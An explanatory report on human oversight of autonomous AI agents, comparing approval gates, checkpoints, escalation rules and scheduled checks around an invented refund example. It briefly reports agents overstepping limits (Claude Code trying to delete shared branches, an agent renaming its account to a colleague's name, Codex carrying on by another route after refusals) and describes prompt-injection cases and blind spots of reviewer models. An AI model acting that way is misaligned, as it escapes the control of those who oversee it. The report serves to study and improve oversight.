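# Overseeing autonomous AI agents: how organisations can see what agents do and keep the benefit of delegating to them

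## How an agent works through a task, and where oversight can act

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing and using tools, for example to run commands, edit files, query databases or send emails. A chatbot, by contrast, produces text and leaves any action to a person. Programmers were the first to adopt agents. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the AI company Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions by agents running on its models. Software engineering accounted for almost half of these actions, while customer service, sales, finance and online commerce each made up a few percent at most.

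Oversight of an agent includes anything that lets the people responsible for it see what it is doing and stop or correct it. A person can easily oversee a five-step task by reading every step. But organisations now give agents tasks that take hundreds of steps, and a person who checks every one can lose the time that delegating should have saved.

### The agent loop

An agent consists of a model and a program around it, which engineers call the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how the two work together in Codex, the coding agent of the AI company OpenAI. Other agents differ in detail but follow much the same cycle:

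1. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's instruction, descriptions of the available tools, and the rules on what the agent may touch.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a final message or a tool call, which is a request for one action, such as running a command or changing a record.
3. The harness carries out the tool call and adds the result to the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt and produces the next tool call, and so on until it produces a final message and control returns to the user.

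A run is the sequence of steps an agent takes on one task. A trace is the record of a run, showing each step, what led to it and what followed. Many agents write a plan early on and revise it as results come in, and Codex has a built-in tool for this. Bolin notes that a single instruction can set off hundreds of tool calls.

In this loop, the model can act only by producing text that requests an action, which the harness then executes. This matters for oversight because a person, a fixed rule or another model can intervene between the request and its execution.

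The prompt grows with every step, and a model can read only so much at once, so at some point the harness replaces the history with a summary. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of some 1,500 papers on long tasks, warns that a summary can keep what the task needs but drop a safety constraint from the start of the run, because no step needs the constraint until the agent is about to violate it. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) adds that summarising also removes evidence of earlier errors from the prompt.

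Agents can also hand work to sub-agents, each of which runs its own loop. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes designs in which one agent plans and others execute, and designs that route parts of a task to specialists with different tools and permissions. A sub-agent takes instructions from the agent above it as it would from a user. Someone who watches only the sub-agent therefore sees an instruction that looks authorised, even if the user never asked for it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this as the reason for a check when its coding agent, Claude Code, delegates work. A second check follows when the results come back, since the sub-agent may have read hostile text in the meantime. Sub-agents also make agents harder to stop. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that halting an agent may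 mean halting its sub-agents as well, and that no method existed for determining when an agent had created one.

### An invented example: 140 refunds

In an invented example, a subscription company learns that its billing system charged some customers twice, and a manager tells an agent to refund them. The agent reads the billing table, finds the duplicate charges and writes them to a working table, issues 140 refunds, emails the customers, and deletes the working table. With one email per refund, this takes 283 tool calls.

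The matching rule treats any two charges to one customer, for the same amount on the same day, as a duplicate. Twelve of the customers had bought two subscriptions, one for themselves and one as a gift, so they receive a refund and an apology even though the company charged them correctly. Those 12 refunds look like the other 128 because each involves a real customer, a real pair of charges and the right amount.

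### Why many steps make oversight hard

Each call in the refund run is acceptable on its own. The error is in how the agent matched the charges, and 12 later steps rely on that match. Deleting a working table is normally routine cleanup, but this one listed which charges the agent had paired. Zhu and Cai (2026) make the general point in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a sequence of permissible calls can lead to an outcome nobody would permit.

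*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that went wrong in this way in a simulated software company. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy the code and start a server. Working in the company chat as an administrator, it renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited. It reported for 81 turns that it was expecting a reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes. An administrator might rename an account, send a message and wait for an answer on a normal day.

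Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to fail. If each step fails with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance that all T steps succeed is (1 − ε)^T. At 99% reliability per step, 100 steps all succeed about 37% of the time, and the 283 calls of the refund run all succeed about 6% of the time. Raising reliability to 99.9% increases the number of steps an agent has an even chance of completing without a failure from about 69 to about 690. People tend to respond to such gains by assigning longer tasks, which lowers the chance of success again.

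Chen and colleagues call this formula a useful null model rather than a confirmed law, and measurements support their caution. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) checked it against 23,392 attempts by ten models. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks. For tasks four times as long, the formula predicts 33%, but the model completed only 22%. The paper attributes this to persistent errors, since an agent that takes a wrong turn tends to keep going. Yet the average across all ten models fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, well above the formula's prediction, so the formula can predict too much or too little success. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that accuracy per step dropped from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third, with little recovery after a first error. Persistent errors would produce this pattern, but later steps may simply be harder.

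*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) showed that a long task can succeed when it is broken into the smallest possible pieces and errors are corrected at each one. This method works where someone can define a correct step. It would not have helped the 12 customers, because every refund correctly followed a bad rule.

The fault in the refund case came early, which is typical. Wang and colleagues traced 95 failed runs back to the first error that mattered. In the 88 runs from their main collection, that error occurred a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible a further two-thirds of the run later. A language model did the tracing, and it placed the error within one step of the human label in only 59% of those runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. If the pattern holds, a reviewer who waits until something looks wrong will usually start looking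 far from the cause.

### When a reviewer can act, and what is visible then

Before the run, a reviewer can see the instruction, the agent's permissions and the plan, if there is one. The refund error is easiest to catch at this point, because the agent hasn't received any data or taken any action, but only if the plan includes the matching rule. A reviewer couldn't spot the error in a plan that contains only "find duplicate charges".

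Before the agent acts, a reviewer judges a single proposed tool call. *ToolSafe* (2026) lists the call itself, the history of the run so far, the user's request and the tool's description as information the reviewer can use. Reviewers often have less. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model receives the user's messages and the tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Anthropic acknowledges a drawback: if the agent names a job that the user never mentioned, the reviewing model cannot determine whether the agent found the name through a query or made it up. Similarly, someone reviewing only the fifty-seventh refund in a run would see a customer, an amount and a plausible reason, but not the 56 refunds before it.

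During the run, a reviewer can see the results of the agent's actions as well as its requests, and can spot patterns as the trace grows, such as 140 refunds where the manager expected 30. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and the agents acted on it in only 7. But agents act quickly, and Chan and colleagues warned that an agent can take many consequential actions before a person notices the first.

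After the run, the reviewer has the whole trace. In the designs that Zhou and colleagues review, the record typically includes every model query, tool call and branching decision, with each action linked to what caused it. An accountant could now compare all 140 refunds with the customers' accounts and pick out the 12, but the money has already gone and people have read the emails.

What a reviewer sees also depends on which organisation they work for. The company that runs the agent can in principle see everything that goes into and out of it, while a tool provider sees only the requests to its own service. The refund company's payment processor would see 140 valid refunds and no matching rule. Even Anthropic, which supplies the model, reports that it cannot reliably link separate requests from its business customers' agents into sessions.

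Older research on levels of automation distinguishes between approving and supervising. An approver has to say yes before anything happens, while a supervisor lets the work proceed and steps in when something looks wrong. The two differ most when the person is away, because an agent that needs approval waits while a supervised agent carries on.

### Two error rates, and reversibility

A reviewer, human or model, can fail by letting through a dangerous action or by stopping a harmless one. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions let through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions stopped. Anthropic calls these the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate. A reviewer that approves every action has a false-alarm rate of zero and a miss rate of 100%, and one that refuses every action has the reverse.

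If a reviewer can't tell the 12 wrong refunds from the 128 right ones, being stricter lowers the miss rate only by raising the false-alarm rate by the same amount. Blocking one refund in ten stops, on average, 1.2 wrong refunds and 12.8 right ones, for a miss rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Blocking half of them makes both rates 50%. The two rates add up to 100% until the reviewer sees something that separates right refunds from wrong ones, such as an account page with two active subscriptions.

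False alarms accumulate over a run just as errors do. If each of the refund run's roughly 270 harmless calls has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one needless stop is above 90%. If every stop has to wait for a person, the agent will seldom finish unattended.

The harm from a miss depends on reversibility, meaning how far someone can undo an action's effects. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) takes this into account when it grades harm from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database 7, and leaking a company's entire source code 10. Irreversible actions seem to be rare overall. In its February study, Anthropic had a model classify individual tool calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The study's example is an email to a customer. Individual tasks can differ widely from that average. In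 the refund run, 140 of the 283 calls are emails to customers.

### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic distinguishes four causes in its March 2026 account of auto mode. An overeager agent understands the goal and tries to help, but goes further than the user would approve. For example, a user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of a code base, and it tried to delete them from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the local copies. An honest mistake is a misjudgement of what an action will affect, as when an agent takes a shared resource for a test copy. The refund agent's matching rule was a mistake of this kind. Planted instructions, which engineers call prompt injection, are text that an attacker has left in a file, a web page or a tool's output to redirect the agent. A customer might try this by typing a demand for a full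 refund into a billing note. The fourth cause is a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in March that it did not currently see this in practice, though it tests each model for it before release.

An agent overreaches when it goes beyond what the user authorised, whatever its reason. Anthropic blocks the action in every case, but the cause affects how far a reviewer can trust the evidence. If the agent made an honest mistake, its explanation is probably a fair guide to what went wrong. An overeager agent's explanation reads like sensible problem-solving, and Anthropic withholds such text from its reviewing model so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. If planted text misled the agent, it could also mislead a reviewing model that reads it. A model with a goal of its own would have a motive to give a false explanation.

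### The trade-off, and five answers to it

Checking more actions before they happen prevents more harm but reduces the benefit of delegating. At 20 seconds each, approving all 283 calls in the refund run takes over an hour and a half, and 20 seconds is not enough to discover a gift subscription. To be sure a refund is correct, the approver has to open the account and compare the charges, which is the job the manager delegated. Zhu and Cai warn that confirming every action can eliminate the value of delegating. In practice, people seem to be less involved when tasks are more complex. Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones, and it suggests that step-by-step approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. With less checking, though, the company finds out about the 12 refunds later or not at all.

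There are five main answers. Most working systems combine several of them, so the dispute is over which should carry the most weight.

- Human approval of each risky action: the agent sends an approval prompt, and a person allows or refuses the action before it happens.
- Checks at chosen points: work stops at checkpoints that someone fixed beforehand, for instance between the match and the first refund, and the agent passes a decision to a person when it meets a condition for doing so, which is called escalation.
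- Limits fixed in advance: permission rules allow, refuse or ask about whole kinds of action, and a sandbox, an enforced boundary on the files, networks and systems within reach, keeps the agent away from everything else.
- Review by a second model: a separate reviewer model reads what the agent proposes to do and allows or blocks it, at a speed no person could match.
- Full records and review afterwards: the agent works without interruption while the harness keeps a complete trace, and people use the trace to find and repair what went wrong.

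## The case for human approval of each risky action

An approval gate holds back each risky action until a person approves it. Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026. Supporters accept a slower agent in exchange for stopping mistakes before they happen.

### How the gate works

In the refund run, the gate would first matter when the agent tries to pay someone:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, say a refund of $40 to one customer.
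2. The harness compares the call with its permission rules. In Claude Code, as Anthropic documents it, the organisation's own programmed checks come first, then rules that deny, rules that require a prompt, the session's general mode, and rules that allow. A call that none of these has settled goes to a person. Deny rules apply even in the mode that turns prompts off.
3. If the call needs approval, the harness records a pending request instead of executing it, and saves the state of the run.
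4. A person sees the tool's name and its arguments, here the customer and the amount.
5. The person allows the call once, allows that tool for the rest of the run, or refuses. After a refusal, the model receives a message in place of the tool's result and chooses its next step.

The last three steps follow OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's software kit for building agents. The kit can store a paused run in a file or database, so no server has to keep running while the approver is away. Approval requests from sub-agents appear in the main run, so an agent can't avoid approval for a refund by delegating it.

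Other frameworks supply similar pause functions. LangGraph, from the company LangChain, waits indefinitely and lets the person edit a call before it goes ahead. LangChain's *Interrupts* warns engineers that a resumed program restarts the current stage from the beginning, so any code before the pause runs again. A stage that emailed the customer and then paused for approval of the refund would send the email twice. In an example from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, a workflow for expense claims waits up to seven days for an answer and receives the approver's name with it.

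If nobody answers a request for approval, the cautious choice is for the agent not to take the action. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this for agents that do cybersecurity work.

### Which actions count as risky

Few people want to approve every read of a billing table, so someone has to decide which actions need a person's approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Small differences between actions can matter. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask, contrasts moving a file to the trash with deleting it permanently. In *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system whose agents browse the web, handle files and write code, a model uses similar criteria to classify each action as needing approval or not. Typing sensitive information into a web page needs approval,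 while an ordinary search query doesn't. The model should require approval when it is unsure.

Anthropic's Claude Code originally asked the user before changing files or running commands, apart from a few safe commands. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began starting new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans with a reviewer model in place of user approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still lists asking the user as the starting setting for Enterprise plans and for people who pay through an API key.

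Codex asks for approval less often because a sandbox limits what it can do without asking. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default it can edit files and run commands inside the project folder, with network access off. It asks before editing files elsewhere or running a command that needs the network, and the request goes to the user unless someone has turned on automatic review.

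Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that both Claude and Codex asked the user for permission by default. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that a permission policy covered, and Michael and Roesner found no way to grant it in advance. They couldn't set a permission policy for the remote browser that ChatGPT's agent mode operates.

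### Why a person should decide

Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face state the position most broadly in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025). They reviewed agent products and research and concluded that "the more control a user cedes, the more risks arise from the system". They found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, which they define as the ability to write and run code beyond limits set in advance. They argue that humans must keep the ability to say "no". *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) states the same position in its title. Zhou and colleagues take a milder view, writing that "full autonomy is rarely appropriate for deployed agents."

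These arguments don't require a person to approve every risky action in advance. Mitchell and colleagues favour agents that leave people some control, and Zhou and colleagues count review after the fact as one acceptable form of oversight. The case for requiring approval needs further arguments, and there are four good ones.

One reason to require approval is that a person can stop a mistake before it happens. If a reviewer rejects a refund the agent proposes, the organisation doesn't have to recover the money later. This matters most for irreversible actions, such as emailing customers. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, nearly all participants were dissatisfied with a task in which the agent sent an email without showing it to them first.

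People also have knowledge that the system lacks. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule is too strict for a traveller who books through a specialist agency and too loose for someone who never wants to share a passport number. Software developers seem to rely on this kind of private knowledge when they answer prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 67% were less likely to allow an action that didn't fit the task they had in mind, and 22% refused to give blanket permission because they preferred to be asked each time. At the subscription company, anyone in customer service would know that people buy gift subscriptions, even if that isn't in any file the agent reads.

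Requiring approval also creates accountability, because the company's records can name the employee who allowed each payment. That employee has a reason to check before approving, and a customer or an auditor has someone to ask for an explanation. But an approver who sees only a customer and an amount takes the blame for the matching rule without having had a chance to stop it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) similarly criticises vague prompts, which leave the user to do the checking without useful evidence. It also points out that access to a shared calendar doesn't give anyone the authority to cancel a colleague's meeting. The accountability argument therefore holds only if the approver has authority over what the action affects and enough information to judge it.

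Finally, an approval gate can work without relying on a second model. If a fixed rule requires approval for refunds, planted text can't override it. Michael and Roesner class prompts to the user as deterministic enforcement for this reason, and they note that AI reviewers remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them. Designs like *Magentic-UI* lose this advantage because a model decides which actions the person sees. Fixed rules also depend on correct labels. For example, Codex always requires approval before a destructive call to a connected app, but only if the tool's description marks it as destructive.

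Mitchell and colleagues end with a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The story supports human judgement, but those people could check one system against another, while someone who answers an approval prompt often has only the prompt to go on.

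In the post that announced the switch to a reviewer model, Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. The usual objection to human approval is that people click "allow" without looking, and in an Anthropic experiment paid testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

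### What a good prompt shows

OpenAI's sample code for its approval gate displays the agent's name, the tool and the arguments, and asks for a yes or no. That can be enough when the danger is visible in the call itself, such as a payment to a forbidden recipient. It fails when the danger comes from earlier steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who wants an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to fill a file called report.csv with the individual invoice rows instead. It then requests approval to send the auditor this file. The tool, recipient and file name all look fine, and none of them shows that the file contains raw invoice rows.

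The proposed remedy is a prompt that repeats the user's original instruction word for word, shows the exact action, and states what the action will do in combination with earlier steps. In the invoice case, the prompt shows that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and is about to send it to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events behind that statement, which always come from a log of what the agent did, not from the agent's own account. If the action's arguments change after approval, the system checks again.

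Hossain and colleagues tested the design on 80 unpaid volunteers, split evenly between four kinds of prompt. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Description and exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
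| Arguments, original instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of organising those facts is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the last design cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either design. Half the requests these volunteers saw were unsafe, which gave them more reason to stay alert than most users have. They still missed 24% of unsafe requests with the best prompt, and took twice as long over it as over the short description.

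An approval prompt should also show whether the action can be undone. Salerno and colleagues suggest naming the recovery method, since deleting a file matters less if a backup exists. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using colour to signal reversibility, giving the reason for the action, and placing a "modify" button next to "approve" and "reject". *When Agents Act Unwatched* also recommends listing the other available options, so that the person isn't choosing only between this action and nothing.

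Some questions that look like requests for approval are requests for information. *DelegationBench* separates "May I permanently delete this file?", which a person can answer with "yes", from "Which of the two files do you mean?", which requires them to specify a file.

Refusals need similar care. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route respected the limits he had meant to set. The researchers want prompts to distinguish between refusing one action ("don't read my password file") and refusing a whole approach ("don't do anything that needs my password"). OpenAI's kit already lets the approver's software attach a message to a refusal. The message could specify which kind of refusal is meant, though this works only if the model follows it.

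### Approving an action or approving a plan

Approving an action allows one call with particular arguments, while approving a plan means accepting a method and leaving the individual calls to the agent. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can explore the code but cannot edit it until the user approves its plan.

People seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Anthropic interprets the gap as a sign of closer scrutiny, which is plausible, but plans also give people more to disagree with and are easy to send back for changes. Even if a plan spells out the matching rule, the agent may later depart from the plan.

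The refund run shows that the usefulness of approval depends heavily on what the person is asked to approve. If the manager has to approve each payment, they receive 140 prompts that all give "duplicate charge" as the reason, and nothing in the prompts distinguishes the 12 wrong refunds from the rest. A manager who gives up after the third prompt and allows the refund tool for the rest of the run never sees the other 137.

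A better first prompt might read: "Refund $40. This customer paid $40 twice on 3 May, and the agent treats any two equal charges on one day as a duplicate. This is the first of 140 refunds." A manager who knows about gift subscriptions would have a good chance of spotting the problem, because the prompt shows the rule behind all 140 refunds. The manager would have to reject the rule as well as the refund, or the agent would move on to the next customer on the list.

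## The case for checking at chosen points and when the agent asks

With an approval gate, the manager in the refund run reviews 140 payments one at a time, but each review involves the same decision about whether to trust the matching rule. The alternative is to let the agent work alone for long stretches and bring in a person at a few well-chosen moments. Supporters argue that attention is scarce and does more good on one decision that shapes the rest of a run than on the hundred that follow from it.

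### Checkpoints and escalation

Safin and Balta (2026) distinguish two kinds of pause in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, which deals with agents in regulated work. A checkpoint stops every run at a fixed step in the workflow, however good the work looks and however confident the agent is. Escalation stops a run only under certain conditions, such as when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold, its inputs contradict each other, or the case lies outside what it is allowed to handle.

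In Safin and Balta's account, the agent decides when to escalate. But the harness can check some conditions for escalation without relying on the agent's judgement, such as how much money and time a run has used, or whether the agent's steps match an approved plan. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) propose writing the required reviews into an application's specification and having separate software enforce it, so that control doesn't depend on any one agent restraining itself.

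Safin and Balta recommend a checkpoint where a step warrants review regardless of what the agent produces. Escalation fits when the agent is reliable on some inputs but not others, and software can detect the doubtful ones during the run. They describe a public-sector organisation whose agents classify incoming documents and email each one to the responsible unit. At first, an expert confirmed every classification before the email went out. As the classifier improved, the organisation dropped this checkpoint and sent an expert only the items with low confidence scores. Mistakes did fairly little harm, because an official who received the wrong document could notice. Safin and Balta give no error rates for either arrangement, so the case illustrates the choice but doesn't show that it was right.

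Escalation's weakness is that it depends on something registering doubt. Nothing in the billing table would have lowered the refund agent's confidence in its matching rule. A checkpoint would have stopped the run anyway, but it would also stop every run in which the rule was fine.

### When a question is worth asking

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the basic rule for asking. An agent can act on its own decision or pass it to a person. Passing it on costs an amount of labour, *a*. Acting wrongly costs a larger amount, *w*, and acting correctly costs nothing. If the agent is right with probability *p*, it should ask when

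(1 − p) × w > a

The agent should ask when the probability of an error times the harm it would do exceeds the harm of interrupting someone. This is the same as asking when p < 1 − a/w, where p is the agent's confidence that it is right, a is the harm of an interruption and w is the harm of an error. If an error is four times as bad as an interruption, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 75% sure. If an error is a hundred times as bad, it should ask whenever it is less than 99% sure.

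The burden of interrupting people is the easiest quantity to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), which applies a similar rule to content moderation, multiplies review time by the reviewers' hourly rate. *LHAW* (2026), a study of long tasks with incomplete instructions, adds the delay while work waits for an answer and the trust an agent loses by asking too much. The harm from an error is easy to estimate for a mistaken refund but hard for a leaked document. Organisations can estimate the probability of an error from the agent's record on similar work, or ask the agent for its own estimate.

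That last source is unreliable. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. They also differed widely in how readily they asked. When the prompt included an accuracy figure, GPT-5-mini usually acted alone unless the figure was below about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano usually asked unless it was above about 91%. An organisation that swaps one model for another could therefore change how often its agents ask, even if their instructions stay the same.

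The rule also assumes that whoever answers gets it right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) relaxes this assumption for a junior agent that can hand a task to a senior one. If the senior agent is right with probability *q*, the junior at its final step should escalate when its confidence is below *q* − *a*/*w*, where *a* is the burden of asking and *w* is the harm from an error. If *a* is 5% of *w*, the threshold is 95% when the senior agent is always right and 85% when it is right 90% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to people, so asking a manager is worth less when the manager's answers are less reliable. Earlier in the task the threshold is higher, because handing over also saves the effort of the remaining steps.

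### Placing checks in a long run

The asking rule treats each decision separately, but in a long run an early error can spoil everything after it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the placement of checks as a scheduling problem. Their team, based at the Georgia Institute of Technology, first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as booking hotels and filling shopping carts. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When a result looked wrong, most went through the same cycle:

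1. Confirm: compare the current state with the expected result.
2. Diagnose: if it looks wrong, go back and read forward, step by step, to the first error.
3. Correct: tell the agent what to do differently.
4. Redo: wait while the agent repeats the work from that step on.

The model picks the checks that minimise the total expected time spent on this cycle. Suppose a user has verified everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. If each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

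T[i,j] = c + P(i,j) × V[j] + Σ F(i,m) × {(m − i) × d + f + (j − m + 1) × r + V[m − 1]}

where the sum runs over every possible position m of the first error, from i + 1 to j. The other symbols are:

- c is the time the user takes to confirm the state after step j.
- P(i,j) is the probability that all the steps from i + 1 to j are correct, which is the product of their success probabilities.
- V[j] is the shortest expected time from a verified step j to the end, meaning the smallest value of T[j,k] over all possible next checks k. After the last step it is zero.
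- F(i,m) is the probability that the first error is at step m, so that every step between i and m succeeds and m fails.
- d is the time to inspect one step during diagnosis. The user inspects m − i of them.
- f is the time to explain the correction.
- r is the time the agent takes to redo one step. It redoes j − m + 1 of them.
- V[m − 1] is the time still to come once the user has verified everything before the error.

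So the user always has to do the check. If there is no error, the run continues from j. If there is one, the user also has to find and fix it, and the run resumes from the step before the error. Zhou and colleagues leave out f when they compare schedules, because someone has to explain each correction wherever the checks are placed. In their full model, the effort of checking and correcting can vary from step to step.

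The formula for T[i,j] depends on later values of V, so the solution starts at the end, where there is always a check, and works backwards. The paper's example has five steps with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and every cost is 1. From step 4, the next check can only be at step 5. An error there has probability 0.15 and costs one unit to diagnose and one to redo, after which the user is back at step 4. This gives V[4] = 1 + 0.15 × (2 + V[4]), or about 1.53. From step 3, the expected time is 3.06 with a check at step 4 and 2.39 with the next check at step 5, so it is better to skip the check at step 4. The procedure repeats this comparison for each earlier step and stores the best next check.

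In Zhou and colleagues' published schedule, a user who has verified step 1 checks again after steps 2, 3 and 5. The equation as printed gives a sparser schedule. From step 2, the expected time is 3.72 with a check after step 3 and 3.22 without one, so a run from the start would have checks only after steps 2 and 5. Both schedules place checks closer together in the unreliable early steps and further apart in the reliable later ones.

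The schedule depends heavily on how reliable each step is. In a 16-step image-editing task, the model's schedule has a check after nearly every step when each step succeeds 70% of the time or less, and a single check at the end when each step succeeds 99% of the time. Checks are further apart when confirming takes longer. They are also further apart when diagnosing or redoing work is faster, because an error found late then takes less time to fix.

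### A trial with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community. They supervised a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart in 8 steps, edited an image in 12, or played the cooking game Overcooked in 16. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with the model's checks and once with a check only at the end. The two versions had different content but an error in the same place. The researchers varied the order and added one error-free trial so that people wouldn't expect a mistake every time.

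Average completion time fell by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. Confirming took longer in total, but diagnosis and redoing took less time. The reduction was 17% for shopping, 16% for Overcooked and 7% for image editing, but it depended mostly on when the error occurred. Intermediate checks cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late. Checks near the start therefore help most where errors come early, as they mostly did in the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced. The trial can't show how often errors come early, because the researchers chose where to put them.

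Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred a single check at the end. Most (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their work. One participant compared the agent to a new employee whose manager looks at their intermediate work until they have earned some trust.

The trial supports checking partway over checking only at the end, which is a fairly weak alternative. It didn't test having people approve every step, or using checkpoints that an experienced manager had chosen by hand. Every timed comparison also used a run that contained an error. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have no error and the extra checks would only add time to them, so the average time saved in practice would probably be less than 13.54%.

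### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that people can tell a correct state from an incorrect one. Once the user approves a step, the model treats that step and everything before it as correct. But in 5 of the 40 trials in the preliminary study, participants failed to identify an error. In two of these, which involved hotel bookings, it wasn't clear what counted as wrong. In the other three, which used Overcooked, participants saw an odd result but couldn't find its source. If a manager glanced at a list of 140 plausible matches that contained 12 mistakes and approved it, the model would treat the whole list as correct.

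A more serious limit is that the model treats every error as only a loss of time, because it assumes the agent can always go back and redo the work, which isn't possible with a sent email. With steps that are 99% reliable, the model's best schedule for the image-editing task is a single check at the end. For a run of payments, the same schedule would put the check after the money had gone. Zhou and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest counting money and risk as well as time when work has to be redone, and requiring checkpoints before high-stakes actions however accurate the agent is, but they leave both to future work.

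*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends checks before changes that are consequential and hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when an action affects people other than the person who delegated it. It warns that a checkpoint after a payment "records consent too late". *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that organisations study how their agents have failed and put checks at the points where a person could still have changed the outcome.

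*READY or Not* (2026) replaces the formula with a trial. An organisation runs the agent on representative cases from its own workflow and picks the cheapest oversight policy that stays within set limits on reliability and risk. It then tests that policy, unchanged, on cases it held back. The trial can account for harm that redoing the work cannot repair, but only if the test cases include such harm, and a modest set of cases is likely to miss rare disasters.

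### How people supervise coding agents in practice

Many programmers have moved away from approving each action without anyone telling them to. In its February 2026 usage study, Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent's starting and its stopping.)

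Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent. In its view, newcomers have little reason to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures also fit other explanations. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so automatic approval may have risen partly because people changed a setting they disliked. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. The study doesn't report whether interruptions came soon enough to prevent harm.

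The agent also stopped itself. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic found that the agent stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to seek approval before an action in 11%. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Some of those interruptions might have been unnecessary if the agent had asked first.

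These figures cover one company's product, used mostly for software, between late 2025 and early 2026. Claude itself did the classifying, and the researchers could not read the underlying sessions because of privacy rules. Anthropic adds that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. Programming is also unusually easy to supervise, because a developer can run the code and see whether it works. Stepping in when something looks wrong may work less well in finance or law, where checking a result can take as much expertise as producing it.

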